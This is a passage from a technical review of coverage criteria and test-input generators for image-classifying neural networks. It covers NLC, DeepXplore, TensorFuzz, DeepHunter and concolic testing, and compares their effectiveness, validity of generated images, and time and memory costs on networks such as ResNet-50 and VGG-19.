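Yuan and colleagues also compared the CIFAR-10 test set with adversarial examples made from training images. Using training images was sensible, because any increase in coverage would then have to come from the alterations rather than from new subjects. They expected the adversarial examples to score higher because these revealed more errors. On ResNet-50, NLC rose by 1.0 for the test set, 2.4 for the Carlini–Wagner examples and 22.9 for examples from the projected gradient descent attack. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage also ranked the adversarial sets above the test set, so this result alone doesn't distinguish NLC from them.

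To distinguish between these criteria, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks and kept only the alterations that left the network's prediction unchanged. They expected the original test set to score higher because it had ten times as many images. It did so on NLC for all three networks and both attacks. On ResNet-50, however, the images altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack raised strong activation coverage by 2.3 percentage points, while the full test set did not raise it at all. They took this as evidence that strong activation coverage responds to unusual activations rather than to errors.

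Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug can cover far less code than a large suite that triggers none. They also argue that an altered image may be a useful test even if the prediction stays the same, because it lies closer to the boundary between two classes. A small later change to the network could change the image's label.

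To test this, they used the tool DeepCrime to create 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network with deliberately inserted faults. The original test set revealed the faults in 44 mutants, and the altered images revealed them in 46. They present this as a counterexample to the assumed order.

A gap of two mutants is very weak evidence that the altered images are better. Even if they killed the same 44 mutants as the ordinary images and two more, both of the extra kills would go to the altered images by chance a quarter of the time. If each set killed some mutants that the other missed, a gap of two would be even more likely to arise by chance. The experiment does suggest that altered images with unchanged labels can detect faults about as well as ordinary ones, which casts doubt on the assumed order. It doesn't show that a smaller set would do equally well, unless the altered set was again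 a tenth the size of the original.

I would therefore give more weight to the mathematical objections to NLC than to this experiment.

### Order and layers

Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times to measure how much their order affects NLC. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was 7.46% for ResNet-50, 8.74% for MobileNetV2 and 10.42% for VGG-16.

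Effects of this size could not have changed the ranking of the suites in the ResNet-50 noisy-copy comparison, where each suite scored at least twice as high as the next. They matter more when a developer wants to know whether a few hundred new tests have improved a suite. If the scores of two ImageNet suites differ by 5%, the order of the images alone could explain the difference. Averaging over many shuffles would help, but it would make the score much less convenient to update as tests arrive.

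Like NLC, cluster coverage can depend on the order of the inputs. This criterion, which Yuan and colleagues included in their comparison, counts a new cluster whenever a trace is farther than a chosen distance from all existing clusters. Suppose the distance is 1.5 and three images produce activations of 0, 1 and 2 in a single neuron. In that order, the images at 0 and 2 each start a cluster, so the count is two. If the image at 1 comes first, the other two join its cluster, and the count is one.

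A separate problem is that one layer can dominate the total when NLC adds up its layers. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset they tried. Dividing by $m_l^2$ corrects for the number of neurons in a layer but not for the size of their activations. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, its covariances are 100 times as large.

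This last layer appears to be the network's 1,000 class outputs, because the 27,560 neurons that Yuan and colleagues list for ResNet-50 on ImageNet equal its 26,560 convolutional feature maps plus 1,000 outputs. Although the criterion is meant to describe every layer, most of the score therefore seems to come from variation in the class scores, which testers can see without examining the inside of the network. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, as code-coverage tools do for files and functions, or rescaling the layers before adding them. With separate scores, however, one test suite may do better than another in some layers and worse in others, so neither is better overall.

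### Would the determinant be better?

Kim and colleagues also object to reducing a covariance matrix to a sum of absolute values, because very different matrices can have the same sum. They give two examples:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{bmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\qquad\Sigma_2=\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, neuron 2 is correlated with both neuron 1 and neuron 3. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 are correlated with each other but not with neuron 2. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both matrices, so NLC gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant instead. It is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes, so it grows with the cloud's volume. The determinant is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second.

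The determinant also does better than NLC on the clown example. With only the wall and the clown, it is $4\times4-4\times4=0$, because two points lie on a line and enclose no area. Adding the face and the car raises the determinant to $4\times4-0=16$, whereas NLC falls from 4 to 2.

But a measure that separates the two matrices doesn't necessarily show which suite is better. The largest eigenvalue, another option that Kim and colleagues discuss, ranks them in the opposite order, at 5.41 for the first matrix and 6 for the second. Neither pattern of correlation makes its suite a more thorough test than the other.

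The zero in the clown example points to a more serious difficulty. Three tests are the minimum for a non-zero area in a layer of two neurons, and four for a non-zero volume in a layer of three. In general, a suite of $n$ tests spreads in at most $n-1$ independent directions, so

$$\det\Sigma=0\quad\text{whenever } m\ge n$$

for a layer of $m$ neurons. The widest convolutional layers of ResNet-50 have 2,048 feature maps. With each map counted as one neuron, any suite of 2,048 or fewer images scores zero there, whether it contains 2,000 varied photographs or 2,000 copies of one photograph. If each position in a map counted as a neuron, the minimum would be far higher.

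Even with more tests, the determinant stays at zero if a single neuron's output never changes, or if one neuron's output always follows exactly from the others, as happens with softmax probabilities because they add up to 1. A non-zero determinant can also be too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number. If a layer had 2,048 eigenvalues of 0.5, their product, the determinant, would be about $10^{-616}$. Using the logarithm avoids this, but the logarithm of zero is undefined.

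Adding a small constant to each diagonal entry would make the determinant positive for any suite. But the tester would have to choose the constant, which breaks the requirement that a criterion need no settings. The constant would also have a large effect on small suites, because it would supply all the spread in directions the tests had not explored.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant would not solve NLC's other problems. For a single neuron it is just the variance, so new tests could still lower it. Summing squared deviations from a fixed centre, such as the training average, instead of averaging them around a moving one would prevent this, and the order of the tests would not matter. But repeated copies of the same image could then raise the determinant, and it would still have no maximum.

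A finite list avoids these problems, and Input Distribution Coverage obtains one without using the tested network's activations. Kim and colleagues use a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to reduce each image to a small set of features. They then measure which combinations of those features the tests include, much as DeepCT does with neurons. They report that the resulting score correlates strongly with fault detection. The score can reveal gaps in the variety of the images, but not which parts of the tested network they exercise. Two networks trained for the same task would get the same score on the same images, even if one had a serious fault.

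## Generating test images that raise coverage

A coverage score can show that no image in a suite activates a certain neuron, but not what kind of image would. Searching photographs for one is slow, and an altered photograph may work just as well. Researchers therefore write programs that take an existing image, called a seed, and change it until it meets a coverage requirement the suite has missed, makes the network fail, or both. DeepXplore uses gradients to decide how to change the seed. Fuzzers change it at random and then make further changes to the images that produce new activations. Concolic tools write the requirement as a set of inequalities and solve them for the image.

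### Gradient search

The gradient of a neuron's output with respect to the image lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel's value increases. Adding a small positive multiple of the gradient to the image therefore raises the output. In the three-neuron network used earlier, $u_1=x_1-x_2$, and the input (1, 1.5) gives $u_1=-0.5$. The gradient of $u_1$ is (1, −1), so adding 0.3 times the gradient gives the input (1.3, 1.2), where $u_1=0.1$.

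DeepXplore takes such steps with two aims, to make one of several similar networks disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. Pei and colleagues combine these aims in one objective. Let $c$ be the label that all the networks give the seed, $F_k(x)[c]$ the probability that network $k$ assigns to that label for image $x$, and $f_n(x)$ the output of an uncovered neuron $n$. The program picks one network, $j$, at random and tries to maximise

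$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

It then works through these steps:

1. Choose an uncovered neuron and compute the gradient of the objective.
2. Adjust the gradient so that it permits only realistic changes, and move the image one step along it.
3. If network $j$ still agrees with the others, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, save the image, record which neurons it activated, and take the next seed.
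5. Stop when neuron coverage reaches the target.

For image classifiers, Pei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1. At these settings, a drop of 0.5 in network $j$'s probability counts as much as a rise of 5 in the neuron's output. The program updates its coverage record only when the networks disagree, so an image that activates a new neuron without causing a disagreement does not raise the recorded coverage.

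This method can fail when a ReLU neuron is off. Small changes to the image then leave the neuron's output at 0, so its gradient is 0 and the search can't use it to choose a change. The step in the example worked because it used $u_1$ before the ReLU. A tool that averages a feature map avoids the problem if at least one position is active, because the average then has a nonzero gradient. A neuron in a fully connected layer has no other positions to average over, which may be why Pei and colleagues found some neurons there very hard to activate.

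### What DeepXplore changed and what it found

To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues limited DeepXplore to three kinds of change. It could brighten or darken the whole image, alter the pixels in one small rectangle to imitate a blocked camera, or darken several tiny patches to imitate dirt on the lens. Apart from a set of sample pictures, all their image experiments changed only the overall brightness.

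Brightness changes use very little of the gradient. The gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, but the program uses only the sign of their average to decide whether to make every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and the step size of 10 that Pei and colleagues used, about 25 steps in either direction turn any image completely white or black. A tester could try all 50 or so versions of a seed without computing a gradient.

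The table shows the results on ImageNet. Each run started from 2,000 seeds, but the times come from a separate experiment, which used 35 seeds and left out the fully connected layers.

| Network | Disagreements found | Time to full neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1,969 | 43.6 s |
| VGG-19 | 1,976 | 45.3 s |
| ResNet-50 | 1,996 | 42.7 s |

DeepXplore thus found a disagreement for almost every seed, and the deepest network took no longer to cover than the others. The similar times are only weak evidence that the method scales, because the default threshold was 0. At that threshold, a feature map counts as active if a single position is positive, so the search had little left to cover. The number of disagreements may also partly reflect the task, since networks choosing among 1,000 categories can easily differ over two similar ones.

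Pei and colleagues also compared suites of equal size. On average, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than randomly chosen test images and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. To isolate the effect of the coverage term, they ran the program on MNIST three times with $\lambda_2=0$ and three times with $\lambda_2=1$. The term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The average distance between a generated image and its seed grew by 7% to 30%, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But when only the brightness can change, a greater distance means a larger change in brightness, and the images could all be much darker than their seeds without being diverse.

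The oracle depends on the networks being different enough to disagree. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered versions of itself and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find a first disagreement. It took an average of 69.6 steps when the networks differed by one filter per layer, and 616.1 when their training sets differed by 100 of 60,000 images. When the training sets differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. A developer who compares two successive versions of the same network may therefore see few disagreements, even if both versions are often wrong.

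### Fuzzing with TensorFuzz

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where a program called a fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and keeps those that execute new code. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, the corpus, which initially contains only the seeds. It repeats the following loop:

1. Choose an input from the corpus.
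2. Add random noise to it, and clip the result to the normal range of pixel values.
3. Run the network on the new image and record a chosen set of activations.
4. If the activations are new, add the image to the corpus.
5. If the image causes the kind of error the tester is looking for, save it as a test.

The loop needs no gradient, so it can search for errors that can't be expressed as a smooth objective. Images that trigger new activations go back into the corpus, so small changes can accumulate over later rounds.

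The fuzzer chooses an input added to the corpus at time $t_k$ with probability proportional to $e^{t_k-t}$, where $t$ is the current time, so recent additions are more likely to be chosen. If a large corpus had gained one input per unit of time, the newest input would have a 63% chance of being chosen, and the newest three together would have a 95% chance. Odena and Goodfellow found this method faster than choosing uniformly. They reasoned that changing a recent input is more likely to produce new coverage.

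They rejected neuron coverage as a guide because a few images can complete it, and sign-sign coverage because it has no obvious extension to residual networks. Instead, they treat an image as new if its activation trace $a(x)$ is farther than a chosen distance $L$ from every trace in the corpus:

$$\min_{c\,\in\,\text{corpus}}\lVert a(x)-a(c)\rVert>L$$

An approximate nearest-neighbour search makes this check fast. Counting the images that pass it gives cluster coverage, which has no maximum, so the fuzzer cannot run out of obligations as it can with a finite list. $L$ still matters, because nearly every image counts as new when $L$ is very small and hardly any does when it is very large. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the class scores or the layer just before them. The fuzzer then explores the network's outputs and hardly examines its inner layers.

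The first experiment used a fully connected MNIST network with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined numerical result. No MNIST image produced a NaN. The fuzzer found an image that did in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

The second experiment compared a 32-bit MNIST classifier with a copy reduced to 16 bits, as developers do to make networks run on phones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. Starting from test images and changing each pixel by at most 0.4, the fuzzer produced a disagreement for 70% of the seeds it tried, while random search with the same number of changes produced none. These results are clearly better than random search, but they come from one small task and do not establish that the method works on deep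 convolutional networks.

### DeepHunter's limits on image change

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) built *DeepHunter*, a fuzzer for larger image networks. It processes images in batches because a graphics processor can run many through a network at once. Any of six criteria can guide it, including neuron, multisection and boundary coverage. The program saves each misclassified image as a test and groups the rest into a new batch, which it keeps if the batch raises coverage.

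DeepHunter alters images in ways a camera might. Four transformations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). The program moves the pixels of a given seed only once, because repeated shifts and rotations could make the picture meaningless, but it can change their values many times. After each such change, it counts the altered pixels, $L_0$, and finds the largest alteration to any pixel, $L_\infty$. For an image with $S$ pixels, it accepts the result only if

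$$L_0<\alpha S\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_\infty<255\,\beta$$

where the tester chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A few pixels may therefore change completely, or all of them may change a little. If the program has rotated the seed, it measures these changes against the rotated copy, since otherwise a rotation of a few degrees would count as a large change to thousands of pixels.

The program also rations its effort. It makes more attempts on images that are still far from the limits, and it prefers batches it has rarely used. If it has already used batch $B$ $f(B)$ times, the probability of selecting it is

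$$P(B)=\max\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{f(B)}{\gamma}\right)$$

For example, with $\gamma=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, a new batch has a probability of 1, a batch used five times has 0.75, and a batch used 18 or more times has 0.1. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* uses a similar rule for individual seeds, noting that random changes often produce tests that hardly raise coverage.

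Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each criterion on seven networks. They started from 1,000 correctly classified seed images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet. Each table cell shows the coverage of the seeds, then the coverage after fuzzing.

| Criterion | LeNet-5, MNIST | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 58.0% → 70.8% | 41.9% → 46.2% | 4.8% → 9.4% |
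| Multisection coverage | 20.6% → 78.4% | 41.1% → 84.1% | 23.9% → 51.6% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.3% → 11.3% | 0.04% → 3.1% | 0.1% → 3.2% |
| Strong activation coverage | 0.2% → 19.2% | 0.1% → 3.1% | 0.1% → 3.8% |

Coverage rose in every case, including on ResNet-50, but adding images can never lower these scores. The baseline was the original 500 or 1,000 seeds, and the larger suite added altered copies of them. The increase therefore shows that the altered images reach new activations, but not that the guidance helped. A fuzzer that ran for 24 hours and kept images at random would have been a better baseline.

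A coverage criterion can saturate early and stall a fuzzer at a low score as well as at 100%. Guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter found no misclassified images on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, whereas it found at least 6,100 with each of the other five criteria. After 24 batches, no new image activated another neuron, although coverage was only 10.8%. DeepHunter then stopped adding batches, so it could only make single changes to the images it already had, and one conservative change was rarely enough to fool the network.

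### Solving for a missing obligation

Random changes may never meet an obligation as specific as a sign-sign pair, which requires two neurons in adjacent layers to change sign while all the others in the earlier layer keep theirs. Sun and colleagues calculate the image instead. Their method works because a ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are on and which are off. A neuron that is on outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and one that is off outputs 0, so each later neuron is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

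The same holds for max pooling if the tester also fixes which position in each block is the largest. A skip connection is an addition, so it is already linear. The obligation, the on-off pattern and the allowed pixel values then become linear inequalities. Finding the smallest change to the image that satisfies them all is a linear programme, for which efficient solvers exist.

The three-neuron network is small enough to solve by hand:

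$$u_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad u_2=x_2,\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2)-2$$

Suppose the suite contains the input (3, 1), which gives $u_1=2$, $u_2=1$ and $v=1$. To cover the pair $(u_1,v)$, it needs a second input for which $u_1$ and $v$ are negative and $u_2$ is still positive. With $u_1$ off and $u_2$ on, the formula for $v$ reduces to $x_2-2$. Let $d$ be the larger of the changes to the two coordinates. Solvers cannot handle "less than zero" exactly, so the programme asks for values of at most −0.005:

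$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise } d\quad\text{subject to}\quad & -d\le x_1-3\le d,\qquad -d\le x_2-1\le d,\\ & x_1-x_2\le-0.005,\qquad x_2\ge0,\qquad x_2-2\le-0.005\end{aligned}$$

The last inequality keeps $x_2$ at or below 1.995, and $x_1$ must be at least 0.005 below $x_2$. The smallest possible change to $x_1$ is therefore 1.01, from 3 to 1.99, which requires $x_2=1.995$. At this solution, (1.99, 1.995), both $u_1$ and $v$ are −0.005. The input (1, 1.5), which covered the same pair in the earlier example, changed $x_1$ by 2.

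The smallest possible change leaves the neurons only just past zero, so rounding can change their signs. Odena and Goodfellow point out that matrix multiplication on a computer is not exactly linear, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A tester should therefore run the network on the solution and check that the signs are right.

### Concolic testing and its cost

In concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), a tool runs an ordinary program on a concrete input and records which condition held at each branch. It then reverses one of those conditions and solves for an input that would take the other branch. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* applied the idea to neural networks, and the tool DeepConcolic followed in 2019.

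The tool runs an existing test image and records which neurons are on. It keeps as much of that pattern as the obligation allows, reverses the signs that must change, and passes the resulting linear programme to a solver. If there is a solution, it becomes a new test and can serve as the starting point for the next obligation. Sun and colleagues state that the method is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this holds only for the pattern they fixed. A different pattern in the earlier layers might still have a solution, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the obligation is impossible to meet.

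On ten fully connected MNIST networks, the method covered 86.7% to 100% of the sign-sign pairs, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. On the three networks that were timed, one linear programme took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop.

The largest of those networks has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons. Pairing each neuron with every neuron in the next layer gives about 23,600 pairs, and covering them all would take nearly five hours at one solver call per pair. Sun and colleagues kept only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron. This left 3,120 pairs, which would take well under an hour, and gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples.

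The linear programme becomes much harder to solve with depth because it has a variable for each pixel and for each neuron in the layers up to the condition neuron. The largest one that Sun and colleagues timed had 1,164 variables. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 13.5 million neurons, and a programme for a pair near the output would need a variable for nearly all of them. They considered the method suitable for small and medium-sized networks and wrote a gradient search for larger ones.

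That search starts from an image $x_1$ and an altered copy $x_2$. If too many other neurons have changed sign, the program moves $x_2$ closer to $x_1$. Otherwise, it moves $x_2$ farther away. It repeats this until the pair meets the obligation or the program reaches its step limit. On VGG-16, the search was run on 2,000 sampled pairs of neuron groups for each of three group sizes, and 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial. The method runs on a deep network, but unlike constraint solving, it cannot rule out a pattern when the search fails.

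### Whether generated images keep their labels

All of these generators reuse the seed's label or compare networks, so a test is useful only if a person would still recognise the picture. Sun and colleagues, for instance, assume that any image close enough to a correctly labelled one has the same label, which is reasonable for tiny changes. In their VGG-16 experiments, about half of the pixels changed, but each of those changed very little.

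Numerical limits become less reliable as they get looser. If a tester sets DeepHunter's $\alpha$ to 0.02, 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can change from black to white, which might be enough to turn a 3 into an 8. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same setting allows a patch of 31 by 31 pixels to change completely, enough to hide a small object. TensorFuzz's limit of 0.4 also looks generous if pixel values run from 0 to 1, since a mid-grey pixel could turn almost black or almost white. Odena and Goodfellow assumed that nearly all images within this limit still had a clear class.

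Such limits can also reject valid images. Darkening a photograph by a third changes every pixel, many of them by a large amount, but the subject is still easy to recognize. A generator kept within a small distance of the seed will therefore miss many ordinary changes in lighting and weather. Loosening the limit lets in images whose correct label has changed.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) checked the output of five generators with automated validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but valid images did not always keep the expected label. If a generator turns a 3 into a neat 8, for example, the image is a valid digit, but a network that classifies it as an 8 is correct even though the expected label is 3. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time and did less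 well on datasets with rich visual detail, so they are least dependable on the kind of photographs that deep networks are used for. A generator's error count is therefore an upper limit on the number of real errors until someone has checked a sample of the images.

### Realistic changes and generative models

More recent work favours realistic changes over small ones. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) modified DeepHunter to apply fog, rain, motion blur and zoom blur as well as changes in brightness and contrast. It dropped the limits on pixel distance because they suit adversarial examples better than real road conditions. The images should resemble real failures more closely, but without a numerical limit the fuzzer can add so much fog that a traffic sign becomes unreadable. The original label remains correct only if the tester chooses sensible strengths for each effect.

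Vekariya and colleagues also changed how the fuzzer chooses seeds. They started with every correctly classified test image and counted how many had led to at least one misclassified copy after 15,000 rounds. On average, 7.0% of the seeds had done so with TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent additions, and 64.6% with DeepHunter's. Their own rule, Equalized Sampling, reached 77.6%. It takes seeds from the queue in turn and skips any whose original image has already been used about 100 times.

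The cap on reuse probably explains little of this gain. If each round uses one seed, a fuzzer with a cap of 100 could still use only about 150 images over all 15,000 rounds. Varying the cap between 50 and 250 also changed the result by only about one percentage point. Taking seeds in turn is the more likely cause. Using more seeds should make the tests more varied, though Vekariya and colleagues treat the figure as a diagnostic, not a goal.

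Vekariya and colleagues compared neuron, multisection and boundary coverage with surprise coverage and a newer measure, latent space class dispersion, as guides for the fuzzer. Latent space class dispersion is the average distance between the activation traces of test images and the centre of their class. Adding an ordinary image can lower this average, whereas a coverage criterion should never fall when tests are added. The fuzzer avoids this problem by comparing each altered image only with its parent and keeping it if it lies farther from the class centre. Similarly, when guided by surprise, it keeps an image that is more surprising than its parent, even if the image doesn't fill a new bucket. The search therefore pushes images steadily away from the training data instead of spreading them over all degrees of surprise.

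These measures are much faster to compute. Averaged over the four datasets, a run guided by class dispersion took 128 minutes, compared with more than two days for multisection coverage. This is mainly because the tool reads only the last fully connected layer, which has one output per class, while multisection coverage tracks every neuron. TensorFuzz also saves time by not examining most of the network. The largest network in the study was a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, so the results don't show how any of these fuzzers would behave on a ResNet or on ImageNet.

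Fog and rain fit easily into a fuzzer but not into a gradient search. In a later version of their paper, Pei and colleagues explain that it is difficult to compute gradients for changes in the weather, and point to generative adversarial networks as a possible solution. Such a network, $G$, learns from real pictures to turn a short list of numbers, $z$, into an image. Since $G$ is itself differentiable, a program can search over $z$ instead of the pixels:

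$$\nabla_z f(G(z))=J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x f(x),\qquad x=G(z)$$

Here $f$ is the objective, such as the output of an uncovered neuron, and the matrix $J_G(z)$ describes how each pixel responds to each entry of $z$. A small step in $z$ can change the weather coherently across the whole scene, whereas a step in pixel space tends to produce noise. But the search can only produce pictures like those $G$ has learned to make, so it may miss the rare scenes a tester wants. The label can also change gradually as $z$ changes, and pixel distance can't be used to detect this because the whole picture changes at once.

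## Measurements of coverage and cost as networks grow

A coverage criterion can fail on a large network in three ways. The tool may need too much time or memory to compute the score. The score may be easy to compute but depend on obligations that few images can meet. Or almost every test suite may get the same score, so that a tester can't use it to choose between them. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 avoids the first two problems, since it takes seconds to compute on ResNet-50 and is easy to satisfy, but it has the third. Ma and colleagues found that it was almost 100% for every test set they tried, on every network from LeNet-1 to ResNet-50.

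### Scores on ordinary test images

In 2018, Ma and colleagues measured their DeepGauge criteria on five networks, using 10,000 MNIST digits for the LeNets and 5,000 ImageNet photographs for the two larger networks. ResNet-50 has 176 layers in the table because the researchers counted steps such as pooling and batch normalisation as layers.

| | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
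| Neurons | 52 | 148 | 268 | 16,168 | 94,059 |
| Layers | 7 | 8 | 9 | 25 | 176 |
| Multisection coverage, $k=1{,}000$ | 64.5% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| Multisection coverage, $k=10{,}000$ | 37.3% | 39.7% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Boundary coverage | 43.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Strong activation coverage | 38.5% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 61.5% | 62.2% | 49.3% | 58.8% | 26.8% |
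| Top-3 neuron coverage | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% | 42.3% |
| Top-1 patterns | 76 | 787 | 1,136 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Multisection coverage was lower on the ImageNet networks than on the LeNets, but ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG-19 despite having nearly six times as many neurons. Ma and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that more complex networks are harder to cover, although they write on the companion website that a network's main region becomes harder to cover as the network grows.

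The different sizes of the test suites complicate the comparison. With $k=10{,}000$, the highest possible coverage is 50% for the photographs and 100% for the digits, and activations spread evenly at random would give about 39% and 63%. Relative to these random scores, ResNet-50 reached 58%, the LeNets 59% to 63%, and VGG-19 only 34%. By this measure, ResNet-50 was about as easy to cover as the LeNets.

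At $k=1{,}000$ both suites could reach 100% coverage, but ResNet-50 did score well below the LeNets. Its size may be the reason, but so may the profiling data. Ma and colleagues set the neurons' ranges with 60,000 digits for the LeNets and more than a million photographs for the ImageNet networks. A larger collection contains more extreme images, which widen the ranges and lower the score.

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 share a dataset, but the tool seems to have read values at different points in the two networks. VGG-19's neuron total includes each convolutional map only once, probably after the ReLU. ResNet-50's total includes a map at several steps, and about 73% of its neurons are read before a ReLU, where values can be negative. Values read after a ReLU tend to cluster at 0, which leaves more sections of a neuron's range empty.

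The corner-case scores support this explanation. Doubling the boundary score and subtracting the strong activation score gives the share of neurons whose output fell below its training minimum on at least one image. It is 3.5% for ResNet-50 and 1.0% for VGG-19, as one would expect if most of ResNet-50's readings could go below zero and VGG-19's could not. ResNet-50's higher multisection score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of depth.

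By contrast, top-1 coverage fell from 58.8% on VGG-19 to 26.8% on ResNet-50. ResNet-50's widest convolutional layers have 2,048 maps, and if a random map came first for each photograph, 5,000 photographs would cover about 91% of them, so the number of photographs doesn't explain the low figure. A minority of maps must come first for most photographs. The others may come first only for unusual photographs, or never for any picture.

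### How many obligations there are

The first two fully connected layers of VGG-19 have 4,096 neurons each, which makes the criteria easy to compare. The table gives the number of obligations under each criterion for one of these layers, except for sign-sign coverage, which pairs neurons in one layer with neurons in the other. The last column gives a theoretical minimum, which assumes that images can drive every neuron to any value the tester wants.

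| Criterion | Obligations | Fewest images that could meet them all |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 4,096 | 1 |
| Boundary coverage | 8,192 | 2 |
| Multisection coverage, $k=1{,}000$ | 4,096,000 | 1,000 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 16,777,216 | 4,097 |

Only one condition neuron may change sign between the two images that cover a sign-sign pair. Covering all the pairs therefore takes at least 4,097 images: a starting image and one more for each of the 4,096 condition neurons. That minimum would be enough only if each of those changes flipped all 4,096 decision neurons, so a real suite would need far more.

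Neural Coverage (NLC) has no obligations, but its covariance matrix for one of these layers also has $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers takes a modest 67 megabytes, and any set of images fills the whole matrix. Covering the same number of sign-sign pairs is a huge search problem, because the tester must find two images that meet each pair's conditions.

Multisection coverage is also easy to store. With $k=10{,}000$, the 94,059 neurons of ResNet-50 have about 941 million sections, which take 118 megabytes to record at one bit each. Covering them is harder, since each image reaches at most 0.01% of the sections.

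### Time and memory

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan and colleagues timed 11 criteria on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a server with one Nvidia RTX 2080 graphics card.

| Criterion | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.3 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2.3 |
| Boundary coverage | 2.4 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 3.6 |
| NLC | 4.4 |
| Multisection coverage | 8.3 |
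| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis version | 14.3 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 37.3 |
| Cluster coverage | 75.9 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 431.5 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 432.5 |

Most criteria can therefore be computed quickly on a 50-layer network, at least for small images, partly because of better code. Yuan and colleagues found that the published implementations mostly looped through neurons and images, and that testing tools spent over 80% of their time computing coverage. Rewriting the criteria as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster. If an older paper reports that a criterion is slow, the cause may therefore be the paper's code rather than the criterion.

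The slowest criteria compare each new image with a long list. For top-k patterns and cluster coverage, the list grows as the tests run. For the distance version of surprise, the list contains the traces of all the training images, so the computation grows with the training set as well as the network. Yuan and colleagues found that this version took more than 12 hours for one test suite on ImageNet, while criteria that need a small, fixed amount of computation per image took several minutes.

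Scaling up the CIFAR-10 timing gives about the same figure. Comparing 50,000 images with a million training traces takes 100 times as many comparisons as comparing 10,000 images with 50,000 traces, and 100 times 432.5 seconds is 12 hours. The running time is even more of a problem when the criterion guides a fuzzer, because the fuzzer needs a new score after every change. With a six-hour limit, a fuzzer guided by this version produced 889 images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 31 for the ImageNet one.

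The Mahalanobis version required too much memory. Yuan and colleagues calculated surprise over all 27,560 neurons they counted in the ImageNet ResNet-50, with a separate covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes. Together, these matrices have $1{,}000\times27{,}560^2$, or about 760 billion, entries and take up 3 terabytes. NLC stores one matrix per layer and ignores covariances between layers, so it needs only 29 million entries, or 117 megabytes.

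This doesn't rule out the Mahalanobis version for large networks, because testers normally apply it to one layer. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the matrices for 1,000 classes would need about 17 gigabytes of memory, which a server can hold. But ImageNet has only about 1,000 training images per class, too few for a covariance matrix of 2,048 neurons to have an inverse. The tester would have to choose a narrower layer, drop some neurons or share one matrix among the classes.

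NLC's low memory use depends on counting each feature map as one neuron. The first convolutional layer of VGG-19 has 64 maps but 3.2 million positions. If each position counted as a neuron, the matrix for that layer alone would have about 10 trillion entries and take up 41 terabytes.
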